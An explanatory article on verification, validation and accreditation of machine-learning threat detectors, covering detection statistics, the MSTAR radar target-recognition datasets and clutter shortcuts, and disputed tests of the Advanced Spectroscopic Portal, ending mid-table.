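# Verification, validation and accreditation of machine-learning threat detection systems

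## What verification, validation and accreditation mean for a learned detector

A threat detection system takes readings from a sensor or a computer network and raises an alarm when they show signs of something dangerous, such as a weapon, an explosive, a drone, a military vehicle or malicious code. In a learned detector, a machine-learning program uses examples to work out the rule that separates the dangerous from the harmless, so no engineer writes it.

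Verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A) is a procedure for deciding whether a computer model is good enough for a particular job. The US armed forces developed it for simulations. Verification means checking that developers built the system as specified. Validation means checking that the system does what its users need in the conditions of its intended use. The intended use is a written statement of what the system is for, where it will be used, against which threats, and what role humans will have. Accreditation is a named authority's official decision that the system is acceptable for one stated use.

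A hypothetical device in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) illustrates the differences. It samples the air at intervals and uses machine learning to check each sample for chemical weapons. If an air base wanted several of them along its fence, the specification might call for one sample a minute, recognition of six named agents above stated concentrations, and an alarm within thirty seconds. Engineers would verify the device by checking that it meets each requirement.

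The device can pass every item in its specification and still be useless at the base. For example, the laboratory may have recorded all its training samples in clean, dry air, while part of the fence runs beside a taxiway full of jet exhaust. Validation should reveal this problem because it tests the device against the conditions at the fence and the needs of the guards, rather than against the specification. The accrediting authority must then make a decision that test results alone can't settle. It might accept the device for the north fence, away from the aircraft, but refuse it for the taxiway, or it might refuse it everywhere because the guards couldn't cope with the false alarms.

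Youngblood, Pace and colleagues (2000), in *Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, call accreditation a management judgment for this reason. They summarize verification as determining whether developers built the thing right, and validation as determining whether they built the right thing.

With a learned detector the data need the same treatment as the model, since the data largely determine what the model does. For the device at the fence, the work might divide like this:

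| | Data | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Each label matches the substance that was in the test chamber | The model reaches the specified performance on samples kept out of training |
| Validation | The samples include the exhaust, heat and humidity of the real fence | The guards get alarms early enough, and few enough, to act on |
| Accreditation | The authority approves this dataset for training fence detectors | The authority approves this software version for the north fence, with a guard confirming each alarm |

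### Origin in simulation

By the 1990s the US military was using computer simulations to train pilots, design weapons and rehearse battles, but it was unclear how far to trust the results. In 1994, as Youngblood and colleagues recount, the Department of Defense ordered the services and defence agencies to set up policies for the verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A) of their simulations. The department followed this with Instruction 5000.61 in 1996.

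The Department of Defense's current *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines verification as determining that a model accurately represents its developer's conceptual description and specifications. Validation is determining how accurately the model represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Accreditation is the official certification that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose, and the accreditation authority is the person or organisation responsible for approving that use. The statement of intended use must cover the class of problem, how the user will apply the model and the kind of output it will produce.

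Accreditation therefore applies only to a specific use. If an authority has accredited a radar simulation for training operators, anyone who wants to use it to choose between two radar designs needs a new accreditation decision.

The Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-3022, *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Models and Simulations* (2008), provides templates for four documents: an accreditation plan, a verification and validation plan, a verification and validation report, and an accreditation report. The accreditation plan sets the criteria for acceptance. The verification and validation plan lays out tests relevant to those criteria, and the verification and validation report gives the results, the model's limitations and any unresolved issues.

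Criteria need to be set before the tests, because someone who has seen the results can choose criteria to fit the results. Youngblood and colleagues found that accrediting authorities usually state their criteria too late and in too little detail. For Wargame 2000, a missile-defence simulation, the validation team had to turn the users' general objectives into testable criteria. The developer then checked how these criteria would affect cost and schedule, and the authorities published the final list.

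The word "model" means something different for learned detectors than for simulations. A simulation model represents something else, such as an aircraft or a battle, and validators can compare it with the original. A learned model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which developers fit to examples. It turns a sensor reading into a score and does not obviously represent anything, so the natural substitute is to compare its output with ground truth, the independent record of what was present during a test.

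The Department of Defense guidebook applies Instruction 5000.61 on verification, validation and accreditation to learned models and their data, although it notes that no procedures or standards for doing so had been published as of February 2025.

### From training data to alarm

*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) divides building a learned model into collecting and labelling data, preparing the data, and experimenting with the model until it performs well. For the chemical detector, technicians would pass known agents and ordinary air through the instrument and label each reading with the substance that produced it. They would then filter out noise and put the readings on a common scale.

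The model is often a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a reading and produces a score, say between 0 and 1. At first the scores are meaningless. The training program compares each score with the label, calculates which small changes to the weights would have reduced the error, makes those changes and moves on to more examples. After enough rounds, readings with an agent in them mostly score high and the others mostly score low. Computer-vision models can have hundreds of millions of weights, and an engineer generally cannot tell what an individual weight is for by looking at it.

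Developers keep some of the labelled data out of training. They use one part, called the validation set, to tune the model during development, though this tuning has little to do with validation in the VV&A sense. They use another part, the test set, to measure the finished model. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) adds an independent test set that developers never see.

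A score is not yet an alarm. Someone has to choose a threshold *t*, and the detector sounds whenever the score *s* is at least *t*. Two probabilities then describe its performance:

- Probability of detection = P(*s* ≥ *t*, given a threat), the share of real threats that the detector reports.
- False alarm rate = P(*s* ≥ *t*, given no threat), the share of harmless samples that set it off. For equipment that runs continuously, operators may prefer a rate per hour.

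Raising the threshold can only lower both figures or leave them where they are. Lowering it does the opposite. With invented but plausible numbers, the same trained network might behave as follows at one sample a minute:

| Threshold | Probability of detection | False alarm rate | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98.5% | 4% | 58 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 14 |
| 0.8 | 85% | 0.2% | 3 |

A receiver-operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false alarm rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only selects a different point on the curve, so detecting more attacks at the same false alarm rate requires a better detector. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold, because a device that alarms on every sample detects 100% of attacks.

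No operating point on the curve is correct on technical grounds alone. The Department of Defense guidebook illustrates this with its chemical detector example. If a contract rewards only successful detection, training will penalise misses heavily, and false alarms may rise until the device is unusable. Even the bend in the curve, where the trade between detections and false alarms looks most favourable, may be wrong for a particular mission.

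### Rare threats

Suppose that 1 sample in 100,000 contains an agent, and that the threshold is 0.5, with 95% detection and 1% false alarms. The single dangerous sample produces 0.95 true alarms on average. The 99,999 harmless ones produce about 1,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 999.99) ≈ 0.00095,

or about one in 1,050. In general, if *p* is the share of items that are threats, *D* the probability of detection and *F* the false alarm rate, the share of real alarms is *Dp* / (*Dp* + *F*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, *F* dominates the result. Perfect detection would improve the figure only to one in about 1,000. Moving the threshold to 0.8 would improve it to about one in 240, at the price of missing 15% of attacks instead of 5%. For half of all alarms to be real, the detector could afford about one false alarm in 105,000 harmless samples, and demonstrating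 a rate that low takes hundreds of thousands of harmless test samples.

The guards could wait for a second alarm, but errors in successive samples are probably not independent. The exhaust that set off the detector at 10:00 may well still be there at 10:01. If the errors were independent, two alarms in a row would occur for 90% of lasting attacks and for 0.01% of pairs of harmless samples, and about one double alarm in twelve would be real.

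Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is also a poor measure when threats are rare. A device that never alarms is correct on 99,999 of every 100,000 samples, so its accuracy is 99.999%, higher than the working detector's 99%.

### The operational envelope

All the figures so far hold for some set of conditions. The operational envelope is the stated range of conditions in which users are to rely on the detector; civil transport standards call it the operational design domain. Engineers can state an aircraft's limits in terms of altitude, speed and weather. The limits for the detector at the fence would include temperature, humidity, the agents and their concentrations, and whatever else is in the air. An operating condition is one combination of values for all these factors.

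Performance can differ greatly between conditions inside the envelope, and a single overall detection rate doesn't show this. Suppose the device detects 99% of releases in clean air and 60% in exhaust. A test with nine clean-air releases for every one in exhaust gives an overall rate of about 95%. At a fence where half the releases occur in exhaust, the same device would detect just under 80%.

This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces such shifts to gaps in the training data, training on simulated data, and rare situations that become common. Training tends to make the last problem worse, because a model can reach a low overall error rate by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones.

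Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. Five temperatures, four humidity levels, six agents, three concentrations and five kinds of background make 1,800 combinations, and testing each one thirty times would take 54,000 releases. Testers therefore have to test a sample of the combinations and infer how the detector would perform in the rest.

### Where ordinary software testing falls short

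For ordinary software, a tester can usually work out from the specification what a given input should produce, as with a payroll program and its tax tables. Nobody can write a specification that describes a nerve agent in jet exhaust in terms of an instrument's raw numbers, which is a good part of why engineers use machine learning. The detector learns from examples instead, and these serve as its specification. The National Academies point out that this specification will always be incomplete, because no one can collect data for every possible input.

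A test result can also be misleading. The same report describes a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. That rule fitted the training examples, and a test set from the same collection of photographs would probably have shown bears in snow too, so the system could have scored well on it.

The other assumption that fails is that similar inputs produce similar results. If a conventional sensor works at 10 °C and at 20 °C, an engineer normally assumes that it works at 15 °C. Where physical systems do change abruptly, as aircraft do near the speed of sound, theory generally gives a warning. The Department of Defense guidebook cautions that many learned models offer no such warning. A small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, and regions of bad performance can be scattered through the envelope instead of lying along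 its edges. Standard test designs, which interpolate between tested points, therefore tend to make these models look more predictable than they are.

An ordinary program's output can also change abruptly after a small change in input, as when a line of code treats 14.9 and 15.0 differently. A tester can read that line and test values on either side of the threshold, but can't find such thresholds by reading the weights of a large network. Researchers have methods for proving mathematically that certain small disturbances cannot change a network's answer. The National Academies judged in 2025 that these methods covered only narrow kinds of disturbance and did not scale to large networks. Verification therefore still depends on testing.

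Testers can still use ordinary statistics to get a sound estimate of average performance if they sample at random from the conditions of use, even when the model behaves erratically from one input to the next. But they cannot assume that the result holds in conditions they did not sample, or that a good average limits how bad the worst case can be.

### What the record has to contain

For a learned detector, a standard accreditation regime would have to record data provenance, architecture, performance bounds, environmental limits and failure modes. The nine cases that follow, from radar target recognition to military imagery models, each test some of these.

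Data provenance covers who collected the training and test data, where and when, who labelled them, and what anyone changed afterwards. Without this history, an assessor may be unable to discover, for example, that every chemical sample came from dry laboratory air. Architecture covers the network's design, how its inputs are prepared, the exact software version and the threshold. Smith and colleagues warn that many of these decisions are hard to reconstruct from the finished system, so developers need to write them down as they make them.

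Performance bounds are the detection and false alarm figures that the evidence can support, allowing for the limited number of tests. Environmental limits define the operational envelope and show which parts of it the tests covered. A failure mode is a distinct way the detector goes wrong, with its cause and effect. For example, exhaust hides an agent, so the guards hear no alarm. The accrediting authority can act on an entry that specific, for instance by keeping the device away from the taxiway or putting a different kind of sensor there.

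## Radar target recognition: the MSTAR programme and its operating conditions

Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) was a US programme of the 1990s to develop software that could recognise military vehicles in radar images. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, funded it, and the Air Force's Wright Laboratory managed it. The programme's evaluators developed a way to describe their test conditions, and researchers still use their terms.

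The images came from synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft sends out radio pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes into a picture of the ground, by day or night and in any weather. A tank appears as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where its hull blocks the beam.

The same tank can look quite different in two radar images. Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, explains that turning the vehicle or its turret changes the shape it presents to the radar. Echoes from neighbouring surfaces also reinforce or cancel each other, which produces bright and dark spots in the image. Moving the radar by a few degrees rearranges these spots even when the outline hardly changes. Crews also alter the tank's appearance by opening hatches, attaching fuel drums or parking next to buildings.

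Software that compared images with stored examples would have needed examples of every vehicle from every angle and in every state. MSTAR's developers tried to avoid this by using computer models of the vehicles. *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)* (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 1995) describes a design in which the system picked out a patch of the image and proposed a vehicle type and orientation. It used the model to predict which features the image should have, extracted the same features from the real image, and scored the match. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, saw the main advantage as the wider range of conditions the system could handle, because developers could adjust a model to a new situation without retraining the system.

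### Operating conditions

Ross and colleagues sorted the factors that affect an image into three groups. Known factors, such as the radar's depression angle (how far below the horizontal it points), are on record when the software runs. Class factors, such as the vehicle's type and orientation, are what the software is designed to determine. Noise factors, such as dents, are unknown, and the software isn't designed to determine them.

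A later scheme groups operating conditions by where they arise. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, use three groups: target, sensing and environment. Combined with the list that Keydel and colleagues give, the scheme looks like this:

| Group | Condition | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Depression angle | The radar looks down at 30° instead of 17° |
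| Sensor | Squint angle | The beam points ahead of the aircraft instead of straight out to the side |
| Target | Variant | The tank is a different version of the same type |
| Target | Configuration | The tank carries extra fuel barrels |
| Target | Articulation | The crew has turned the turret or opened a hatch |
| Environment | Concealment | Trees hide part of the vehicle |
| Environment | Background | The vehicle stands in a factory yard instead of on grass |

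The grouping is useful for accreditation because different people control each part. The aircraft's crew choose the depression angle, the tank's crew decide where to point the turret, and nobody controls how wet the grass is. An authority can order that the software be used only at depression angles between 15° and 17°, for instance, but it needs test results for different turret positions because it cannot control where an opponent points the turret.

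The Air Force Research Laboratory also divided the conditions into standard operating conditions, which stay close to those of the training data, and extended ones, which depart from them in a chosen way. According to He, Fu and Fu (2023), in *Review of Automatic Target Recognition Evaluation Method Development*, developers received part of the standard data for training and self-testing, while the evaluators withheld the extended data. A developer who had seen the extended images could have tuned the software to them, and the test would then have mostly measured that tuning. Ross and Mossing (1999), in *MSTAR evaluation methodology*, list independent evaluation among the main lessons of the programme's first three years of testing.

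A condition is "extended" only in relation to the training data. An image taken at a 30° depression angle is extended for software trained at 17° but standard for software trained at 30°. *Operating condition modeling for ATR fusion assessment* (Kahler, Blasch and Goodwon, 2007) therefore adds the algorithm's training as a fourth group of conditions, beside sensor, environment and target. So a written operating envelope for a learned detector is incomplete without a list of the conditions in the training set.

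### Accuracy, robustness, extensibility and utility

Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997), in *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, proposed four kinds of performance, which depend on how the test data relate to the training data and to the conditions that the system's models represent. For a model-driven system, the most natural reading is:

| Concept | Where the evaluator measures it | Example |
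|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Test conditions that the training data cover | A tank in its usual state, from a familiar angle |
| Extensibility | Test conditions that the models cover but the training data don't | A turned turret, which the system has never seen but can predict |
| Robustness | Test conditions that neither covers | A damaged tank, when the models include no damage |
| Utility | All the conditions of real use | Whatever the aircraft meets on its missions |

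This reading of robustness fits the programme's 1995 report, which calls a feature robust if noise factors have little effect on it. Evaluators can measure accuracy, robustness and extensibility directly, but they can't measure utility, because a test contains only some of the conditions of use. He and his colleagues therefore treat the three measures as evidence about part of a system's utility.

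Most current recognition software uses neural networks that learn from images and contain no model of a tank. For these networks, there is little difference between extensibility and robustness unless developers add simulated images to the training data. A paper by He and colleagues uses "extensibility" for any test on unfamiliar vehicle shapes or depression angles, and most recent papers report separate scores for standard and extended conditions.

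### The public images

The programme collected images near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996, and later released many of them. In the standard experiment, researchers train a network on 3,671 images of ten vehicle types taken at a 17° depression angle and test it on 3,203 images taken at 15°. Networks now classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

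The test is easier than it appears from the figure. The image counts that Wise and colleagues list for each vehicle add up exactly to the training and test totals if the same fourteen individual vehicles are in both sets. The network is therefore tested only on vehicles it was trained on, seen from an angle two degrees lower.

The score also does not give a probability of detection or a false alarm rate, because every test image contains one of the ten vehicles and the network only has to choose which one. In practice, a pre-screening program would first search a much larger scene for promising patches, many of which would contain no vehicle. One such program picked out 1,160 target-like patches in 100 of the public background scenes, including trees, rocks and small buildings. A complete system would have to reject nearly all of these.

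An evaluator can measure the effect of an extended condition by training the software under standard conditions, changing one condition and seeing how far the score falls. In 1998, John Mossing and Timothy Ross evaluated how sensitive recognition algorithms were to MSTAR's extended conditions. Worrell, Parker and Bryant described how the radar images of some vehicle types differed greatly between variants, which made recognition difficult when the training and test variants differed.

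The public images only partly allow such comparisons. They show three vehicles with parts such as turrets or hatches moved, all at 30° or 45°. These images also come from different scenes than the images of the same vehicles in their normal state. If a network does worse on them, the cause may be the moved parts or the different ground.

### Networks that recognise the background

In the public MSTAR images, the ground around a vehicle, which radar engineers call clutter, carries information about the vehicle's type, though it should not. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces the discovery to Schumacher and colleagues, who showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods got high scores by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it still named the missing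 vehicle correctly more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

In 2021, Belloni and colleagues hid parts of the images from a network already trained on complete ones. Hiding the vehicle cut the network's score from 98% to 27%, and hiding the clutter cut it to 33%, so the network relied on the clutter almost as much as on the vehicle. Part of each drop may have occurred because the network had never seen images with missing pieces in training.

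Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, put a number on the dependence with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Their players were three regions of the image: the target *t*, its shadow *s* and the clutter *c*. Let *v* be the score that the network gives to the correct vehicle type when it sees only the listed regions, with faint noise in place of the rest. The contribution of the clutter is then

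φ(*c*) = ⅓[*v*(*c*) − *v*(none)] + ⅙[*v*(*c*,*t*) − *v*(*t*)] + ⅙[*v*(*c*,*s*) − *v*(*s*)] + ⅓[*v*(*c*,*t*,*s*) − *v*(*t*,*s*)].

Each bracket is the gain from adding the clutter to whatever was already visible, and the weights average this gain over every order of revealing the three regions.

Across eight networks, clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the largest clutter share and the best test score, 98.2%, while AM-CNN had the smallest share and scored 97.2%. Choosing between these two by test score would therefore mean choosing the network that depended more on clutter.

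Li and colleagues found two clues to vehicle type in the clutter. The first was the ratio of the target's brightness to that of the ground, which differed between vehicle types and followed almost the same pattern in the training and test images. When they rescaled the clutter's brightness at random to break this pattern, the clutter contributed less to recognition. Large networks still used it, apparently by learning the second clue, the texture of the ground, which the rescaling had left intact. All the scenes were flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of vegetation affect its radar echoes. It is uncertain why these would correlate with vehicle type, because the details of the collection that might explain it are not public.

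An ordinary test split can't reveal the problem because the background clue works equally well in the training and test images. If one vehicle stood on slightly wetter grass than another during the collection, a network can identify it by the grass in both sets. Adding test images from the same collection would only make the misleading score more precise. To expose the shortcut, a tester has to remove the vehicle, remove the background, or move the vehicle to new ground.

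Shaya did all three with current networks, and trained a separate network for each kind of image so that none was tested on a kind of gap it hadn't seen in training. On MSTAR, blanking out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image left only a narrow border of ground, and the network still identified 73.3% of the vehicles. A network that was given only a square around the vehicle identified 98.5%. These results show how much information the background contains, but they don't prove that a network given the whole image will use it. Changing the scene is a better test of that, but the scenes in the public MSTAR images vary little.

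### ATRNet-STAR

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built *ATRNet-STAR*, a larger dataset to replace MSTAR, which more than half of studies in the field still used. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle, at depression angles from 15° to 60°, in five kinds of scene: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The published total of 194,324 images includes each image in two coordinate systems, so about 97,000 are distinct. Other researchers have begun to use the dataset. *SAR-GTR* (2025), which proposes a new recognition algorithm, uses it because the performance of many algorithms on MSTAR had already peaked.

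Liu and colleagues ran ten recognition networks under standard conditions and under five kinds of extended condition. Guessing would score 2.5%.

| Difference between training and test images | Best score of any network |
|---|---|
| None by design: a random 70/30 split | 96.4% |
| Different radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Different polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | 84.6% |
| Training at 15°, testing at 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% |
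| Training in simple scenes, testing in cluttered ones | 33.6% |
| Training on one 60° range of vehicle directions, testing on the rest | 29.0% |

The extended experiments' smaller training sets can't explain most of the fall in scores from the standard experiment. The polarisation and depression-angle experiments used similar numbers of training images, but their best scores differ by more than 40 points. The 96.4% score is probably inflated, because a random split can put nearly identical views of one vehicle in both the training and test sets.

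The ranking of the networks also changed. ViT came last of the ten under standard conditions, with 76.4%, but first when the vehicles faced in new directions. HDANet, the best network in new scenes, was seven points behind the leader on the standard test. Standard scores are therefore a poor guide even to how two detectors will rank under a particular change.

These percentages come from research networks and parked civilian vehicles, so they don't apply to the imagery models that armed forces now use, but they do show how much a score near 99% can leave out.

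Shaya repeated the background experiments on this dataset to find out why accuracy falls so much in new scenes. Under standard conditions, a network that saw only the background named 63.3% of the 40 types correctly, so collecting images in several scenes had not removed the shortcut. The network with the full image scored 96.8% on images held back from its training scenes and 22.8% in the new scenes. With only the vehicle visible, the score in new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background that had helped in the training scenes reduced accuracy in the new ones. More than two thirds of the answers were still wrong without the background, so most of the loss had some other cause. Liu and colleagues mention that trees and buildings in the cluttered scenes partly hide vehicles and add their own echoes.

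More training on radar images didn't fix the problem. The SARATR-X network had learned from about 180,000 radar images before Shaya trained it on these tasks. On the full standard images of both datasets, it scored almost the same as the ordinary network, which had first been trained on photographs. With the vehicle removed, it scored four to six points higher, which suggests that it relied more on the ground. A developer who replaced one network with the other would see almost no change in the standard score, but the new version could fail in different places. That is a reason to repeat the background tests before re-accreditation.

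### Gaps in the training angles

Shaya also measured how accuracy depends on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. Every network trained on 230 images of each vehicle type, however many angles the images covered. Average accuracy was 57% when the gap was 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. For tests at 45°, training only at 30° gave 71.0%. Taking half the images at 60° instead, which put training angles on both sides of the test angle, gave 71.3%, and taking half at 15° gave 63.9%. Shaya did not test whether more angles might help if each had plenty of images. A record that lists only the lowest and highest training angles would not show the gaps between them. Engineers working on trains and aircraft have developed formal measures of such coverage.

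A gap in training data that affects only some vehicles can be worse than one that affects them all. Shaya trained networks on images at 15° and tested them at 60°, where they identified 22.4% of the vehicles correctly. Shaya then replaced some of the 15° training images with 60° images for 30 of the 40 vehicle types, keeping the total for each type unchanged. Accuracy rose to 68.6% for those 30 types but fell to 9.0% for the other ten. The network had apparently learned to associate 60° images with the 30 types. It labelled 89.5% of the images of the other ten types as one of the 30, compared with 75% expected from random guessing.

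Averaged over all 40 types, the score rose from about 22% to 54%, so the change would have looked like a clear improvement from the overall figure alone. An accreditation record would have to list the vehicles in the training data and the angles at which each appears, and give separate results for each vehicle. The failure is also hard for an operator to notice, because the network gives an unknown vehicle the name of a familiar one instead of reporting it as unknown.

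Shaya suggests a simple runtime monitor that would compare the depression angle of each new image with the training angles for every vehicle type it is considering, and pass the image to a human analyst if the gap is large. This is possible because the depression angle is recorded with the image. The record does not show whether a crew has turned a turret or whether the vehicle is standing on unfamiliar ground.

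## The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal: disputed tests of a radiation detector

The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal (ASP) was a radiation detector for screening trucks and cargo containers at US ports and border crossings. The Department of Homeland Security began the programme in 2004 and cancelled it in 2011, after auditors disputed the early tests and the portals failed later field tests.

The existing system had two stages. A truck drove slowly between two towers that registered radiation but couldn't identify its source, so harmless goods such as ceramic tiles could set off an alarm. After an alarm, customs officers sent the truck to secondary inspection, where it passed through another portal and an officer scanned it with a handheld device that could identify the source. The new portal would detect radiation and identify its source in one pass, so most harmless cargo would not need a second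 inspection.

Many radioactive substances emit gamma rays at characteristic energies. The portal counted how many rays arrived at each energy, and its software used this pattern, called a spectrum, to classify the source as benign, suspect or a threat.

Engineers programmed the software's identification method instead of training a neural network, and they adjusted the method after seeing spectra from the test materials. Any detector can end up fitting the particular examples that developers use to adjust it, whether an engineer changes a few settings by hand or a training program changes millions of weights.

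Congress barred full-scale purchases until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that the portals would bring a "significant increase in operational effectiveness", which effectively made the Secretary an accrediting authority. Certification was due in June 2007, but the department did not define the phrase until July 2008, more than a year after the first formal tests. One criterion was that the portal refer at least 80% fewer trucks with harmless radioactive cargo to secondary inspection, according to *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

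### Rehearsing with the test materials

The department's Domestic Nuclear Detection Office was developing the portals and also ran the tests. In February and March 2007, it tested three contractors' portals at the Nevada Test Site by having trucks carry nuclear and other radioactive materials past them. That September, GAO officials Aloise and Rhodes told a House subcommittee that the test methods were biased (*Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, 2007).

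Before the formal tests, the office held "dry runs" and "dress rehearsals". The contractors recorded the radiation from the test materials and modified their software to identify those materials. The formal tests then used almost all the same materials, mostly in the same combinations, so the contractors could adjust their systems to the test in advance. The test plan listed such adjustments among the purposes of the dry runs.

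The auditors also objected that the tests were not designed to find the portals' limits. In November 2006, experts from the Department of Energy's national laboratories had warned that the test cargo was less demanding than many shipments at foreign ports. The office rejected their suggestion to use harder cargo because it could not obtain the materials before the certification deadline.

The comparison with the existing equipment was also flawed. When a handheld device gives an unclear answer, customs officers are supposed to send the reading to laboratory specialists, but the tests left out this part of the old system's normal procedure.

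### The department's reply

The office answered that its test cargo represented the average at a New York container terminal, and that it had not meant the tests to explore the portals' limits. Aloise and Rhodes pointed out that another of the office's documents described the tests as measuring "capabilities and limitations". Average cargo is also a poor test of a security device, because a smuggler has every reason to look for the conditions in which the device works worst.

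The office had also run special tests with twelve combinations of materials that differed from those in the rehearsals. It described these tests as blind because neither its testing officials nor the contractors knew what the trucks would carry. This was a better check, but the auditors found that some of the nuclear materials were also used to calibrate the portals every day. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had worked out how many runs the formal tests needed, did not help design the special ones, so the auditors could not tell how much statistical weight the results had.

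At the same hearing, the office's director, Oxford (2007), said the test campaign included about 100,000 runs. More runs reduce random error, but they don't remove bias from reusing the practice materials.

The department later appointed a review team, which found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the results. The team said that the contractors' systems were locked during the formal tests and that operators did not know the order in which the threats would appear. The National Academies' *Testing and Analyses of the ASP and PVT/RIID Systems* (2009) reported this finding without checking it independently.

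Locking the software prevents changes during the test, but the auditors objected mainly to changes made beforehand. The National Academies agreed with the auditors on this point, concluding that setup and calibration must use different radioactive sources from the test, even when few sources are available.

### How practice inflates a score

Suppose that ports could encounter 100 combinations of threat and cargo, and that a contractor practises on 20 of them. Afterwards its portal identifies the threat 95% of the time in those 20 combinations and 60% of the time in the other 80. The formal test uses 18 of the practised combinations and two new ones. The expected score is

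(18 × 95% + 2 × 60%) / 20 = 91.5%.

If all 100 combinations are equally common in use, the portal's real rate is

(20 × 95% + 80 × 60%) / 100 = 67%.

An error of that size could reverse a purchasing decision. If the existing equipment identified 75% of threats in every combination, the new portal would score higher in the test but identify fewer threats at the port. A test that used only unpractised combinations would give 60%, a cautious underestimate but much closer to the true rate.

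A score can rise through practice even if the detector doesn't improve. Suppose a contractor tries 20 versions of its software, each of which would identify 80% of threats in the long run, and keeps the one that does best in 20 trials. If the versions' errors are independent, there is about a 76% chance that at least one version gets 19 or 20 trials right. The contractor could honestly report a score of 95% or more for software that will identify 80% of threats at the port. Developers of neural networks routinely compare many versions this way, which is why they need a separate test set.

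The office corrected several of these faults in 2008. It used threat objects that had not appeared in any earlier test or calibration. Customs officers operated the handheld devices, and the laboratory specialists took part.

Aloise and Rhodes had also recommended that a group within the department but separate from the purchasing programme do any further testing. Such a group is needed even if the test materials are hidden, because a developer can keep the materials secret and still leave out hard cases when a deadline approaches. An independent tester also has to keep the materials secret, because scores will be inflated if the contractors have practised on them. The National Academies wanted contractors kept away from tests at working ports, so that the results would reflect the performance of ordinary officers rather than that of a highly trained "golden crew".

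### Alternating models and physical tests

Even in the improved 2008 tests, the office ran each configuration only six to twelve times. If a portal detects a threat in six runs out of six, the lower 95% confidence bound on its detection rate is only 61%, assuming independent runs. Twelve out of twelve raises the bound to 78%. Demonstrating a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence would take 59 runs of each configuration without a miss.

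Threats, shielding, cargo and background radiation combine in far too many ways to test each one like this. Loading containers is slow, and security rules keep weapons-grade material away from working ports. The National Academies therefore advised the office to alternate computer models with physical tests:

1. Simulate the radioactive source, the passage of its radiation through the cargo, and the detector's response, to produce a spectrum.
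2. Run the portal's identification software on many such spectra, and find the configurations in which it should be right about half the time.
3. Test some of those configurations physically.
4. If the results differ from the predictions by more than chance would explain, find out why, correct the model and repeat.

Physical tests are most informative where the model predicts mixed results. If a detector succeeds or fails in every run, testers don't know how much harder or easier the task would have to be to change the result. The 2007 tests had not mapped the transition from success to failure, but the 2008 tests did so for some configurations by making the task harder in steps until detection failed.

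The National Research Council's *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals* (2011), the final report of the same Academies committee, criticized the office for still giving modelling a low priority. The office had mostly relied on "injection studies", which add the recorded spectrum of a threat to that of ordinary cargo and run the software on the sum. These studies give the software more examples to classify, but they can't predict what the detector would record in conditions nobody has measured.

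A small project in 2010 suggested that fuller modelling was feasible. In five weeks, two groups used different programs to simulate tests of the handheld device. Their results agreed with each other and with the physical tests. The National Research Council welcomed the work but wanted the office to extend it to the portals.

Models cannot replace physical tests, because they predict how a detector should perform if its makers built it as designed. A model also needs its own validation before anyone accepts its output as evidence, and US and British defence rules require this validation. If developers train a neural network on simulated spectra and testers test it with spectra from the same simulator, both sets will contain the simulator's mistakes, and a high score won't reveal them.

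Spectra recorded in physical tests can be used to check new software without loading the trucks again, but testers need new recordings once developers have used the old ones to improve their software. The office gave spectra from the handheld devices to Sandia National Laboratories, which ran them through its own identification program. The handheld results improved greatly and in some cases beat the portals', although most of these differences were within the margin of error. This mattered for the purchase because the existing portal and a handheld device together cost about $640,000 over ten years, while the new portal and a handheld device cost more than $1.2 million.

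An attempt to swap software between the contractors' portals failed. At least one contractor's program relied on data that were missing from the standard output file, so it could not reproduce its own results from that file. An accreditation record would have to list every input the software uses, or a later assessor might be unable to repeat the test.

### One score for many conditions

The office summarised each threat's results by averaging all the runs. The National Research Council showed why this misleads with invented figures, given here by level of difficulty:

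| Difficulty | Runs | New portal identifies the threat | Handheld device identifies the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 6 | 100% | 67% |
| 4 | 6 | 100% | 33% |
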